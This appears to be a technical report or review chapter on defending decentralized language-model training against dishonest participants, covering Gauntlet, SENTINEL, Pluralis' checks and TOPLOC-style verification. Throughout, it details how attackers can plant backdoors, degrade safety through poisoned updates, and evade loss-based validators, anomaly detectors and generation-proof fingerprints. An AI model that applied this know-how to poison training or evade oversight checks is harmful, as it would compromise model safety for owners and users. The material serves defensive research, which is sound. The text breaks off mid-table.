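Since κ multiplies the spread of the honest updates, even a good rule can have a large error when honest workers disagree. They disagree partly because each calculates its update from a small random sample of text, and partly because they may hold different kinds of data. Ruan and colleagues proved that both causes leave an error that more training does not remove. If workers send a running average of their recent gradients instead of the latest one, the error from random sampling disappears, but the error from differing data remains. An owner who gives workers random portions of one dataset largely avoids this remaining error. In federated learning, participants keep their own data, so updates from a hospital with unusual patients may be indistinguishable from an attacker's.

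Dishonest workers can shift the result while staying within the spread of honest values. Suppose three honest workers submit 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two colluding workers both submit 0.9. The median is now 0.9, while the honest average is 1.0, and no value looks suspicious. If this happened in 100 rounds, the weight would end up 10 units away from where the honest average would have put it.

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) showed that small shifts do add up in language models, using shifts meant to mark a model rather than damage it. Some participants wanted the marks so that they could later prove someone had trained the model on their data, and the server used robust aggregation to filter the marks out. Existing marking methods made the updates stand out, and the strongest aggregation rule removed them. Marks that kept each update close to the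 honest ones but always shifted it in the same direction could still be detected in the finished model. A saboteur could presumably use similar shifts to damage a model.

That strongest rule was RandEigen, from *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025). It finds directions in which the updates vary unusually widely, discards outliers along them, and repeats until the variation settles. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates times the number of weights. Older rules with comparable guarantees need more computation than Huang and colleagues consider practical for large language models.

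Attackers can also do a lot of harm to a language model without submitting outliers. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with honest participants and malicious ones who trained on harmful conversations. Another model then judged whether the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests were safe. The safety score was 76 out of 100 with no malicious participants and 15 with 30% malicious participants, while the score for general helpfulness rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.2. Multi-Krum raised the safety score only to 21, and the trimmed mean lowered it to 11. When the honest participants trained on a different set of conversations, both rules did worse than plain averaging.

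*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) had already found that Krum and several other defences could not pick out malicious participants in similar training. Tao and colleagues raised the safety score back to about 77 with a small classifier that inspects the updates. They had to train it beforehand on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, so the defence depends on the owner anticipating roughly what an attack will look like.

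### How Gauntlet scores updates

Rules that compare workers with each other need an honest majority, which an open network cannot guarantee. Gauntlet, the system used in training Covenant-72B, instead has a validator test updates on the model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and its first use, on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. The validator needs trustworthy data for these tests. Ruan and colleagues exclude such methods from their analysis because a server often lacks clean data, but an owner who supplies the training text already has it.

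At the start of each round, each worker receives its own portion of the training data. Anyone can work out which portion a worker has from its identity and the round number. The worker must train on this portion but may use more data. It then has a short window to upload its update to a cloud storage folder that the validator and the other workers can read.

The validator's main test measures how much an update improves the model. It takes a random sample D of the training data, computes the loss L with the current weights θ, applies a scaled-down version of the update Δ, and computes the loss again:

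score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. The factor β is smaller than the training step size because a single worker's update is noisier than an average of many, and a full step would often make the loss worse. This test catches empty updates, random numbers and anything that visibly damages the model. It also rewards extra work, since workers who process more data tend to get better scores.

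A worker could still score well by copying someone else's update. The validator therefore repeats the test on the worker's assigned data and compares the two scores. An update trained on that data should usually improve the loss more there than on random text, while a copied update should do so only about half the time. The validator records +1 when the improvement is larger on the assigned data and −1 when it is smaller, and keeps a running average, μ. If an honest worker gets +1 80% of the time, μ settles near 0.6, while a copier's μ stays around zero. The same comparison catches a person who registers several accounts and uploads one update from all of them, but not someone who does the work for each account.

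These tests take a lot of computation, so the validator also runs fast checks on a larger group of workers to catch updates that are missing, late or in the wrong format, and workers whose copy of the model has drifted from the shared one. Each worker sends two values from each of the model's tensors (its blocks of weights), and the validator compares them with its own to measure drift. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each training round moved every weight by the same fixed amount, so the average difference showed roughly how many rounds a worker had fallen behind, and the limit was three. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it by about three quarters.

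A worker's score varies a lot from round to round, even if they do the same thing every time. The validator therefore ranks the workers it tests in each round and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. Like a chess rating system, OpenSkill estimates a player's strength from repeated contests, and it works even when players meet only occasionally. A worker's final score is their OpenSkill rating multiplied by μ.

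The validator then selects the highest-scoring workers, 15 of them in the first run, and only their updates go into the model, with equal weight. The score also determines each worker's pay. The validators could test only five workers' updates per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates went in based on the workers' past records, without a loss test that round. As with BOINC's adaptive replication, a worker could build up a good record and then cheat, and here the damage would carry over into later rounds.

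The last safeguard is scaling. Without it, a worker with a good rating could wreck the model with one enormous update before its ranking fell. The first run gave every selected update the same overall size. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues instead scaled updates relative to the median size. In the example with five workers, the median size is 1.0, so −50 would become −1 and the average would be 0.6. Scaling removes most of the damage, but the dishonest worker's update still counts as much as an honest worker's and pulls the average in the wrong direction.

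In a 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues tested the ranking in simulations. A worker who processed twice as much data clearly outranked a normal one, and a worker three steps out of date soon fell behind. Neither worker was malicious. The researchers acknowledge that the system remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour that the scoring does not detect, but argue that many of the more sophisticated robust rules add too much overhead or slow training down.

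### The Covenant-72B run

The 72-billion-parameter run began in September 2025. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, almost all web text, ending with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material. In each round the workers trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their GPUs were busy about 94.5% of the time.

The participants could exchange updates that quickly because the run used a training method called SparseLoCo. It divides each update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each value sent takes 2 bits for the rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold compression. An update for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes instead of 290. Each participant keeps what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's update, so small but persistent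 changes are eventually sent.

Compression this heavy also prevents some robust aggregation rules from working in their simple form. A worker effectively sends zero for 63 of every 64 weights. The coordinate-wise median is therefore zero for any weight that fewer than half the workers send, so most of the model would never change.

The validator accepted up to 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 workers submitted an update each round, and 16.9 of those updates made it into the model. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different participant IDs over the whole run. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can change owners. But one owner can also hold several IDs, so there may have been fewer than 70 participants.

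The table compares the result with two models trained in data centres, LLM360's K2 and Meta's Llama 2, and with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet by whitelisted participants. The figures are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly without examples in the prompt.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
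| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
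| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two data-centre models despite being trained on less text, although the models differ in data and training recipe as well as in where they were trained. Its lead on MMLU came from the final training phase, which used better data and raised the score from 62.5 to 67.1. The two data-centre models are also old. According to the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but it is a little old-fashioned for 2026. Lidin and colleagues call the run the largest of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a competitor, disputes this and points to a 107-billion-parameter model it trained in July 2025 with technology developed with China Mobile.

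The run shows that strangers can join and leave a large training run without approval and still produce a competent model. But few individuals have eight B200 GPUs, and all the updates passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report by the developer, Covenant AI, explains that the validator with the largest stake (or the most trustworthy one) also keeps the saved copies of the model that workers load when they join late or fall out of step. When this validator had problems, such as running out of memory, workers could lose synchronisation. Covenant AI has since broken with Bittensor in a dispute that raised the question of how much power validators should have.

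No one knows exactly what the model was trained on, either. The workers sent only updates, so Covenant AI had to estimate even the number of tokens. The assigned-data test gives statistical evidence that workers used their portions, but it cannot show what else they used. An owner could not use these records to certify, for example, that the training data contained no copyrighted books.

The run also provides little evidence that Covenant-72B's defences can resist a determined attacker, because Lidin and colleagues did not test them with deliberate attacks. On average, seven or eight submitted updates per round were left out of the model, but most rounds had more submissions than the 20 available places, and other updates failed because of slow connections or poor-quality work. The good final model suggests that crude sabotage did not succeed, since it would have shown up in the loss or the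 benchmarks, but does not rule out an attack designed to leave both unchanged.

### Backdoors and the loss score

A backdoor can pass the validator's checks, because the random sample of text it tests on almost certainly does not contain the trigger. The attacker can train properly on the assigned data, add some poisoned examples and submit the combined update. The update would improve the loss, do better on the assigned data than on random text, arrive on time and have a normal size. Gauntlet permits extra training data, so the attacker would not have broken any rule that the validator checks.

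Researchers have not published a test of this attack against Gauntlet, but experiments in a related setting support the reasoning. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas and colleagues had 16 nodes fine-tune a model together, each merging its adapter with those of three neighbours. One node trained on poisoned data so that the model would refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". The researchers measured how often the attacker's neighbours refused such requests, and the final loss on clean text, then repeated the runs with the attacker's adapters excluded.

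| Model and dataset | Refusals with attacker | Refusals without attacker | Loss with attacker | Loss without attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 48% | 1.7% | 1.236 | 1.239 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly-15k | 53% | 0% | 1.372 | 1.365 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 63% | 1.7% | 1.375 | 1.386 |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly-15k | 60% | 0% | 1.486 | 1.485 |

The loss differed by at most 0.011, and in two of the four settings it was lower with the attacker than without. A validator who looked only at these losses would have had no reason to suspect an attack, and might have preferred the backdoored model. Testing for the trigger early would not have helped much either, because in the Llama runs on Alpaca, refusals stayed near the normal level for about ten rounds and then rose sharply.

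The refusal rates may not carry over to a run like Covenant-72B. In the experiments, each node merged only four adapters, including its own, so the attacker made up a quarter of a neighbour's average, compared with about 6% for one worker among 17. The experiments also fine-tuned small adapters instead of training a whole model from scratch. A smaller influence would probably make a backdoor weaker or slower to take hold, but it would not make the backdoor easier to detect from the loss.

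*Defending the Edge* (2025) likewise says that backdoored updates can evade checks based on performance. According to *PoTS* (2025), proof-of-training-data, which also relies on loss patterns, fails to detect backdoors.

Biswas and colleagues tested AlignIns, a 2025 method that flags updates whose direction or pattern of plus and minus signs differs from the rest. It rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and, in the worst setting, still accepted a quarter of the attacker's.

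Their own defence, CHORUS, tests how a model with the received adapter behaves. A node shows the model an example of a refusal and counts how often the model copies it, because backdoored models do so far more readily than clean ones. The node also tries to extract the memorised refusal sentence and checks whether the model already assigns that sentence an unusually high probability. The nodes that received the same adapter pool their results. CHORUS caught every malicious adapter in the main experiments and rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones.

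The defence made the runs take three to four times as long. It also requires an honest majority among each node's neighbours, an assumption that Gauntlet was meant to avoid. It tests only for refusals, so a backdoor that made a model write insecure code would need a different test. To catch backdoors this way, an owner has to guess what the attacker wants the model to do. Backdoors are even harder to catch when workers hold only part of the model, as in the attack by Ersoy and colleagues from a single pipeline stage, because no worker then submits a complete update that a validator could test.

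## Checking participants who each hold part of the model

Robust averaging does not protect the activations and gradients that pass between pipeline stages. Copies of a stage process different batches of text, so their activations are supposed to differ, and the median of those activations would not match any of the batches. Robust averaging can still protect the separate step in which copies of the same stage merge their weights.

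False activations spread further than false gradients. In a pipeline of 16 stages, a false activation from stage 5 distorts the forward pass in stages 6 to 16, and then the gradients in every stage, because those gradients depend on the distorted outputs. A false gradient from stage 5 affects only stages 1 to 4.

### How SENTINEL works

A fault in one stage may first show up at another, so Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis designed SENTINEL to find the stage where it began. Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages, and every activation and gradient passes through one. A verifier only tests whether an activation or gradient resembles what workers at that stage have recently been sending, without repeating any of the workers' computation.

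For this it keeps a running average m of the stage's activations, which it updates at each step:

new m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × (mean across the stage's copies)

If the running average for one activation is 2.0 and the mean at this step is 3.0, the average moves to 2.1. Gradients have their own running average, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Including earlier steps in the comparison proved essential in a test where malicious workers sent outdated activations. When the researchers compared signals only with the current mean, more than three quarters of the workers they banned were honest, and the model trained badly.

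The verifier measures the distance between a new signal and the running average in four ways:

- the average absolute difference
- the squared difference after rescaling both to the same mean and spread
- the share of values with opposite signs
- the difference between the two overall distributions of values, estimated from random projections

The verifier flags a worker if any of its distances falls outside its limits. The limits come from the distances recorded over the last 100 steps. Suppose their median is 0.10 and the middle half of them runs from 0.09 to 0.12, a width of 0.03. With the conventional multiplier of 1.5, the verifier flags any distance at least 0.045 from the median, so 0.055 or less, or 0.145 or more. It keeps adjusting the multiplier to hold false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

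When a verifier flags a worker, it alerts the verifiers later in the pipeline that the batch is tainted. They leave the batch out of their averages and do not count its anomalies against the workers who processed it. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with the stored running average, so the pipeline keeps running and the flagged worker receives no sign that anything is wrong.

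SENTINEL bans a worker immediately if a distance is about 100 times the limit. For each smaller violation it adds one point, and it bans the worker at five points. It removes a point after 100 clean steps in a row, so an honest worker can recover from an occasional odd batch. If more than half the workers at a stage exceed their limits at once, SENTINEL treats this as a change in the data and clears the flags, so a dishonest majority would not be caught.

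### What SENTINEL caught and missed

Most of the experiments trained a 600-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps on 128 workers. The model was split into 16 stages, with eight workers each holding a copy of the same stage. In the runs below, two of the eight workers were malicious at each stage that was open to attack, and only a quarter of the malicious workers were active at a time. A lower loss is better.

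| What malicious workers sent | Share of them caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false (no attack) | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Zeros instead of activations | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise resembling real activations | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Noise resembling real gradients | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
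| Gradients with all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL detected every attack that would have ruined the model, mostly within about seven steps, but it detected none of the workers who reversed the signs of gradients. Reversing the signs doesn't change a gradient's size, and correct gradients from different batches may agree so little in sign that a reversed one doesn't stand out.

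Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm. They prove, under simplified conditions, that such attacks can shift the final model only by an amount proportional to the detection limit. In practice, the harm was modest. The loss was 3.99 instead of 3.82, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability about 16% lower. When the researchers repeated two other attacks with different random seeds, the loss varied by less than 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

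In a harder test, three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. SENTINEL caught 92% of them and kept the loss within about 0.01 of that in a run without attacks. However, about one in six of the workers it banned was honest.

Detection was less reliable in the larger experiments. The largest model had 4 billion parameters and was trained by 176 workers. SENTINEL caught 69% of the malicious workers, and 95% of its bans were correct, for an F1 score (a combined measure of the two) of 80%. The model's loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught none of the workers who added random noise to their activations. It caught all those who sent outdated activations, but more than 60% of its bans in that test were of honest workers. The researchers had not retuned the system for this model.

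They also tested attackers who knew how SENTINEL worked and kept their own running averages, and SENTINEL caught them all. This was only one strategy, and they acknowledge that others may succeed. Coordination also helps attackers. When more than about 60% of the malicious workers attacked at the same time, SENTINEL flagged many more honest workers.

### The cost, and who has to be honest

Having a second worker repeat every job would catch all these attacks, but would use half the machines for checking. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the speed at 6,483 tokens per second with duplication and 12,966 with SENTINEL, in a setup where SENTINEL caught 87% of attackers. Verifiers do not need GPUs. For a 4-billion-parameter model, they priced a worker at $1.21 an hour and a verifier at $0.15, so 32 verifiers would add about 3% to the cost of 128 workers.

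Some pipeline systems already pass every signal through relay machines, which can also serve as verifiers. The researchers tried this with SWARM, one such system, on 128 rented cloud machines. Attackers wrecked the training run when there were no checks, but training proceeded normally with the checks in place.

SENTINEL adds little overhead, but the owner has to run the verifiers or trust whoever does. The owner also needs honest workers at the first and last stages and throughout the warm-up, which lasted 1,000 steps in most experiments. With a shorter warm-up, the limits were unreliable and SENTINEL banned too many honest workers.

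An honest majority at every stage is harder to arrange. If a quarter of 128 workers are malicious and the coordinator randomly divides all 128 into 16 stages of eight, there is a more than 80% chance that at least one stage will have four or more malicious workers, and so no honest majority. Larger stages are safer. By the paper's formula, 16 stages of 100 workers each will all have an honest majority with 99% probability if no more than about 31% of workers are malicious.

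### A backdoor from one stage

The attacks in these experiments were meant to disrupt training, but someone planting a backdoor wants training to succeed so that the owner uses the model.

Ersoy and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, on conversations about finance. They split it into four stages of four layers and gave the attacker the second stage. A worker in that position sees neither the prompts nor the model's answers, so it cannot poison the data. Before the shared run, the attacker prepared a change to its four layers that makes the whole model answer dangerous requests when the prompt contains a trigger word. During the run, it added this change a little at a time and otherwise trained as asked.

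Another model judged the answers to dangerous requests, and the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6% with the trigger in the prompt. The loss on the financial conversations was almost the same as in a clean run, so an owner watching only the loss would not have noticed the attack. The researchers gave the finished model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked in about 60% of cases. When the attacker made the whole change at the start instead of gradually, the safety training removed the backdoor.

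The study used one small model. The attacker had to know the base model and which layers it would hold, and it held the only copy of its stage. In a run with many copies of that stage, merging with honest workers' weights would dilute the attacker's change. Ersoy and colleagues did not measure how much of the backdoor would survive.

Nobody has published a test of SENTINEL against this attack. Ersoy and colleagues left defences to later research, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL does not address. SENTINEL would probably struggle to detect the attack, because verifiers see activations and gradients but not weights, and ordinary training text does not contain the trigger. The attack also changes the model slowly, while the running average keeps adapting. In the four-stage experiment, that average would have come entirely from the attacker's own activations.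 Several honest copies of the stage would provide a better reference, and the altered layers might then stand out even on ordinary text, because activations in the middle of a model can shift without much effect on the loss. The proof about undetected attacks does not rule out this backdoor, because it concerns how well the model trains, and the backdoored model trained well.

Re-execution is better suited to this attack. The attacker changes the weights in a way that the training step would not, so recomputing an affected step from the same weights and incoming signals would give a different result. But the checker would need a copy of that stage's weights and a way to allow for rounding differences, and would have to check a step at which the attacker altered the weights.

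### What Pluralis checked in its own run

Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, in pipeline stages between 14 May and 23 June 2026. *Agora*, the company's report on the run (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), counts 330 contributor machines belonging to 176 operators, far fewer than the thousands of GPUs in the Fair Observer article. About 60 took part at any one time.

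The model had seven stages. Pluralis ran the first and the last itself, and for the first 5,000 of about 60,000 steps it ran all seven. Contributors then joined the five middle stages, each of which typically had four Pluralis machines and about 12 from outside. Relay machines carried every activation and gradient between the stages. Pluralis therefore had most of what SENTINEL needs, though not a guaranteed honest majority at each stage. Yet the report describes no test of whether contributors' activations or gradients were plausible. It describes these checks instead:

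| Check | Carried out by |
|---|---|
| Enough memory, a fast enough connection, and reachable by other machines | Pluralis' admission server |
| Official, unmodified software | Pluralis' admission server |
| Identity | Pluralis' admission server, which issues a signed credential that other machines verify |
| Each machine serves its assigned stage, and only authorised machines report the loss | Pluralis' monitoring service |
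| Hardware faults, invalid numbers in gradients, repeated failure to complete a merge | The contributor's own copy of the software, which shuts itself down |

Of the checks on contributors, the software check is the main protection against deliberately false computation, but Avraham and colleagues do not explain how the server carries it out. Because contributors control their own machines, they can in principle alter a program so that it still gives the server the expected answers, unless the chip verifies the software. Avraham and colleagues also acknowledge that Pluralis has no direct way to confirm that an admitted machine is doing its work. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, called a similar code check in the company's previous run "a weak form of verification" and wrote that it should eventually be extended with checks at each stage.

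Every 20 steps, the copies of a stage merged 5% of their weights. Only Pluralis machines did the averaging, so that a contributor could not disrupt it by dropping out. The machines took a weighted mean with no robust aggregation rule, so false weights from a contributor would have gone into the average.

The final loss was 2.41. Pluralis also trained a comparison model in a data centre for 27,000 steps, and that model's loss was only slightly lower over the same steps. Crude sabotage on any scale would probably have widened the gap, but a backdoor might not have. Contributors held the kind of middle stage that Ersoy and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, although here about 15 other copies of the same stage would have diluted each contributor's changes.

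Pluralis has since removed the relays. *What is Agora?* describes a test run in September 2026 with a 13-billion-parameter model, in which workers routed data among themselves. *Training Architecture* describes a design in which each worker sends its output directly to a worker in the next stage, while a central service tracks who is taking part and their progress. A SENTINEL verifier would have nothing to inspect in this design unless workers sent it copies of their outputs. A dishonest worker could send a correct output to the verifier and a false one to the next stage, so the verifier would also need a copy, or at least a hash, of what the receiving worker got.

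## Checking text generated for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, outside workers can send back text instead of weights or activations, and a validator can reject the text before the owner's machines train on it.

Checking the text is also faster than writing it. A model needs a separate pass to write each token, because each token depends on the ones before it. An 8,000-token solution therefore takes 8,000 passes, one after another. A validator already has the whole text, so it can process every position in a single pass, called prefill.

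INTELLECT-2 used 4.5 times as much computation for generating text as for training, so strangers could do about four fifths of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this share to grow because harder problems need more attempts for each useful solution.

### The INTELLECT-2 run

The run started from QwQ-32B, an open model already trained with reinforcement learning. It used 285,000 problems, about nine in ten in math and the rest in Python programming. In each round, the workers produced 16 answers to each of 256 problems. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, minus a small penalty for missing a requested length.

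The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Without the length penalty, if 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token of a correct answer more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely. If all 16 get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the trainers kept requesting answers until they had a full batch with nonzero advantages.

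Broadcasting each new set of weights took 14 minutes on average, so workers generated their answers with weights at least two rounds old. In an earlier trial on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four rounds did not slow learning. With the shorter answer lengths, the trainers had enough checked answers about 22 minutes after each broadcast. A round of training took about as long, so the trusted GPUs were rarely idle.

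The finished model was slightly better than QwQ-32B at mathematics and programming. It scored 78.8 on the AIME 2024 competition problems, up from QwQ-32B's 76.6, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the amount of reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone.

### The checks in order

1. **Weights.** The hash check on downloaded weights protects honest workers, who could otherwise be punished for answers produced from a damaged file.
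2. **Commitment.** While generating, the worker records the model's final hidden states, the activations from which it predicts the next token. It sends a compact fingerprint of them for every 32 tokens, made with a method called TOPLOC.
3. **Recomputation.** A trusted validator picks submissions at random, runs the text through the correct weights, and compares the hidden states with the fingerprints.
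4. **Endings and token probabilities.** An answer must either reach the maximum length or finish with the model's end-of-text token, and the model must have given that token a probability above 0.1. This stops workers from cutting answers short. The validator also looks at the probability the model gave to each token in the answer. In honest text most are close to 1, whereas text from a smaller model produces a second cluster near 0.
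5. **Choice of problems.** A worker cannot pick easy problems, because a random seed selects them. The seed is the worker's address times the round number, plus the number of submissions it has already made in that round. The validator repeats the selection.
6. **Values and format.** Rewards and advantages must lie within set limits, and the trainer's software must be able to read the file.
7. **Penalties.** If a file fails, the validator rejects it, and the worker is slashed (it forfeits its deposit) and evicted from the run.

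Making the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1%. Jaghouar and colleagues say validation can be up to 100 times faster than generation, and it usually finished within a minute. The advantage may often be smaller, since *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual speed-up from prefill at three to five times. Checking every answer would take 1% of the workers' GPU time if validation were 100 times faster than generation, but 25% if it were four times faster, which is a good reason to check a random sample.

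The listed checks do not verify that rewards are correct. In Prime Intellect's description of the system it built for INTELLECT-2, the workers calculate the rewards themselves, and for programming problems they also run the tests on their own machines. A worker could run the right model and then report a reward of 1 for a wrong solution. That value is within the limits, and none of the checks recalculates it. The owner could recompute rewards for mathematics with little computation, because it only has to compare final answers, but for programming it would have to run strangers' code on trusted machines.

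### How TOPLOC tolerates different GPUs

Two GPUs that run the same model correctly still round differently, so ordinary hashes of their hidden states would not match. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar fingerprints for similar inputs.

TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest values in the hidden states and their positions, since rounding rarely changes which values are largest. It then finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. The polynomial has 128 coefficients, so the worker sends 128 numbers instead of 256. The validator finds the largest values in its own hidden states, evaluates the polynomial at their positions, and accepts the text if the results are close enough to those values.

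Any change to the model that moves those values by less than the tolerance will pass. Jaghouar and colleagues say that TOPLOC reliably detects quantised models, whose weights a worker has rounded to fewer bits to save memory and time. Karvonen and colleagues disagree, saying that its single threshold, meant to suit every model, misses small deviations such as quantisation. But when they fitted a separate detector to each model, they could detect 4-bit quantisation from TOPLOC's fingerprints using relatively few tokens. An owner would therefore do better to set the threshold for the model in use.

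Workers can save money by substituting a cheaper model. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave outputs statistically incompatible with the official weights. These services had paying customers and reputations to lose.

*TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a competing scheme, lists other changes that TOPLOC misses because they barely affect the final hidden states. These include noise added in early layers, small edits to the weights, and prompts with a swapped name or adjective. The competing scheme checks selected layers throughout the model, and its validator does not have to rerun the model.

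Old weights may also be hard to detect. A worker might keep using last round's copy to avoid a 62-gigabyte download. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) compared weights before and after training steps in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the 16-bit format used to run the models, about 99% of the weights were identical after one step, and more than 98% were identical after eight steps, the number in one INTELLECT-2 round. INTELLECT-2 used a learning rate ten times lower, so its successive versions were probably even more alike. A check with enough tolerance for differences between GPUs might not tell them apart. Given the results with delayed weights, using weights only a round or two old would do little harm, but a worker who never updated would contribute less and less.

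### Text that the model did not write

Matching hidden states show that the text and the fingerprint belong together, but not that the model generated the text. A worker can write anything, run it once through the correct model, and send a matching fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues call such a match proof of "reconstructability", as opposed to proof of generation.

This loophole is useful to lazy workers as well as saboteurs. Suppose a small model generates the answer in a tenth of the usual computing time, and prefill on the large model takes a quarter as long as generation. The worker then needs only about 35% of the computing time that honest work would take. INTELLECT-2's test of token probabilities is meant to catch this. It should work well against text written entirely by a weaker model, but a five-word phrase in a solution of several thousand words would hardly change the overall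 distribution.

Shortly after the INTELLECT-2 report, Prime Intellect acknowledged in its *SYNTHETIC-2* announcement (2025) that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes to sampling or arbitrary text fed through the model. TOPLOC's second version addresses this by making the random choice of tokens repeatable. Karvonen and colleagues later tested a similar method, Token-DiFR.

Language models pick tokens partly at random. In one common procedure, the model scores every possible token, and the software adds random noise to each score and chooses the token with the highest total. If the worker and the validator use the same random seed, they add the same noise. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and the noise is 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the worker should choose the second token. A validator whose GPU rounds differently might get 2.11 and 2.39 and choose the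 same token. If the worker submitted the first token anyway, the validator would record a gap of 0.28 between the two totals.

In the experiments, honest workers and validators chose the same token more than 98% of the time. By averaging the gaps, Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needs no extra data from the worker. It also worked when the researchers adjusted a quantised model's randomness to make its text look as probable as the original's, a trick that defeated a test based only on token probabilities.

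A plain average can hide a few large gaps. The researchers simulated a fault that replaced 1% of tokens with a random choice between the two most likely ones. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest results pooled from different types of GPU, the averaged score could not distinguish this fault from normal variation. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved the problem. This matters for poisoned text because a short phrase inserted into a long solution would also produce a few large gaps among thousands of zeros.

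The owner has to assign the seed. A worker who could choose it might generate many answers and submit whichever suited it best.

### Runs after INTELLECT-2

SYNTHETIC-2 was a run to generate training data, open to anyone with a GPU. Its largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, was too big for most workers, so groups of them split it into pipeline stages. If a group's final output passes the validator's check, Prime Intellect takes this as evidence that every worker in the group was honest. If it fails, the validator checks the fingerprints stage by stage, finds the first faulty worker and withholds that worker's reward.

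Another platform, grail, trains models by reinforcement learning with one central trainer and outside workers that generate the answers. Its validators also compare hidden states, using 32 values and a 4-byte fingerprint for every token, with tolerances that adapt to different hardware. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes validators built to check answers far faster than workers generate them.

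Since so few weights change, grail sends workers only the new values. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average update was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, so workers have much less reason to skip a download. Miahi and Belilovsky say that grail's check stops workers from using outdated weights, but they do not report testing it on outdated weights. The objection about arbitrary text also applies to grail's fingerprints, so its validators need a separate test of how the worker chose the tokens.

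Cryptographic proofs avoid tolerances but add far more than 1% to the running time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that a laptop took 6.7 seconds to produce GPT-2's output and another 28 seconds to prove a sample of the computation.

### Poisoned answers that earn full marks

The poisoned solutions that Blagoev and colleagues tested work because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a solution. If the final answer is correct, training reinforces the unwanted words in the reasoning along with the useful ones.

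They studied two set-ups in which nodes share their answers and train their own models. In the vertical one, each node chooses its own problems and writes the whole group of answers to each problem. In the horizontal one, all nodes answer the same problems, and each writes part of every group. In the main experiments, three honest nodes and one malicious node trained 1.5-billion-parameter models for 100 rounds.

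They also tried two defences. The first, a token check, runs each answer through the model and rejects it if any token was not among the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. The second, a judge, is a separate 14-billion-parameter model that reads the answer, writes a criticism and accepts or rejects it. A rejected answer gets no reward.

| Attack | Set-up | Effect on honest models without a defence | Token check | Judge |
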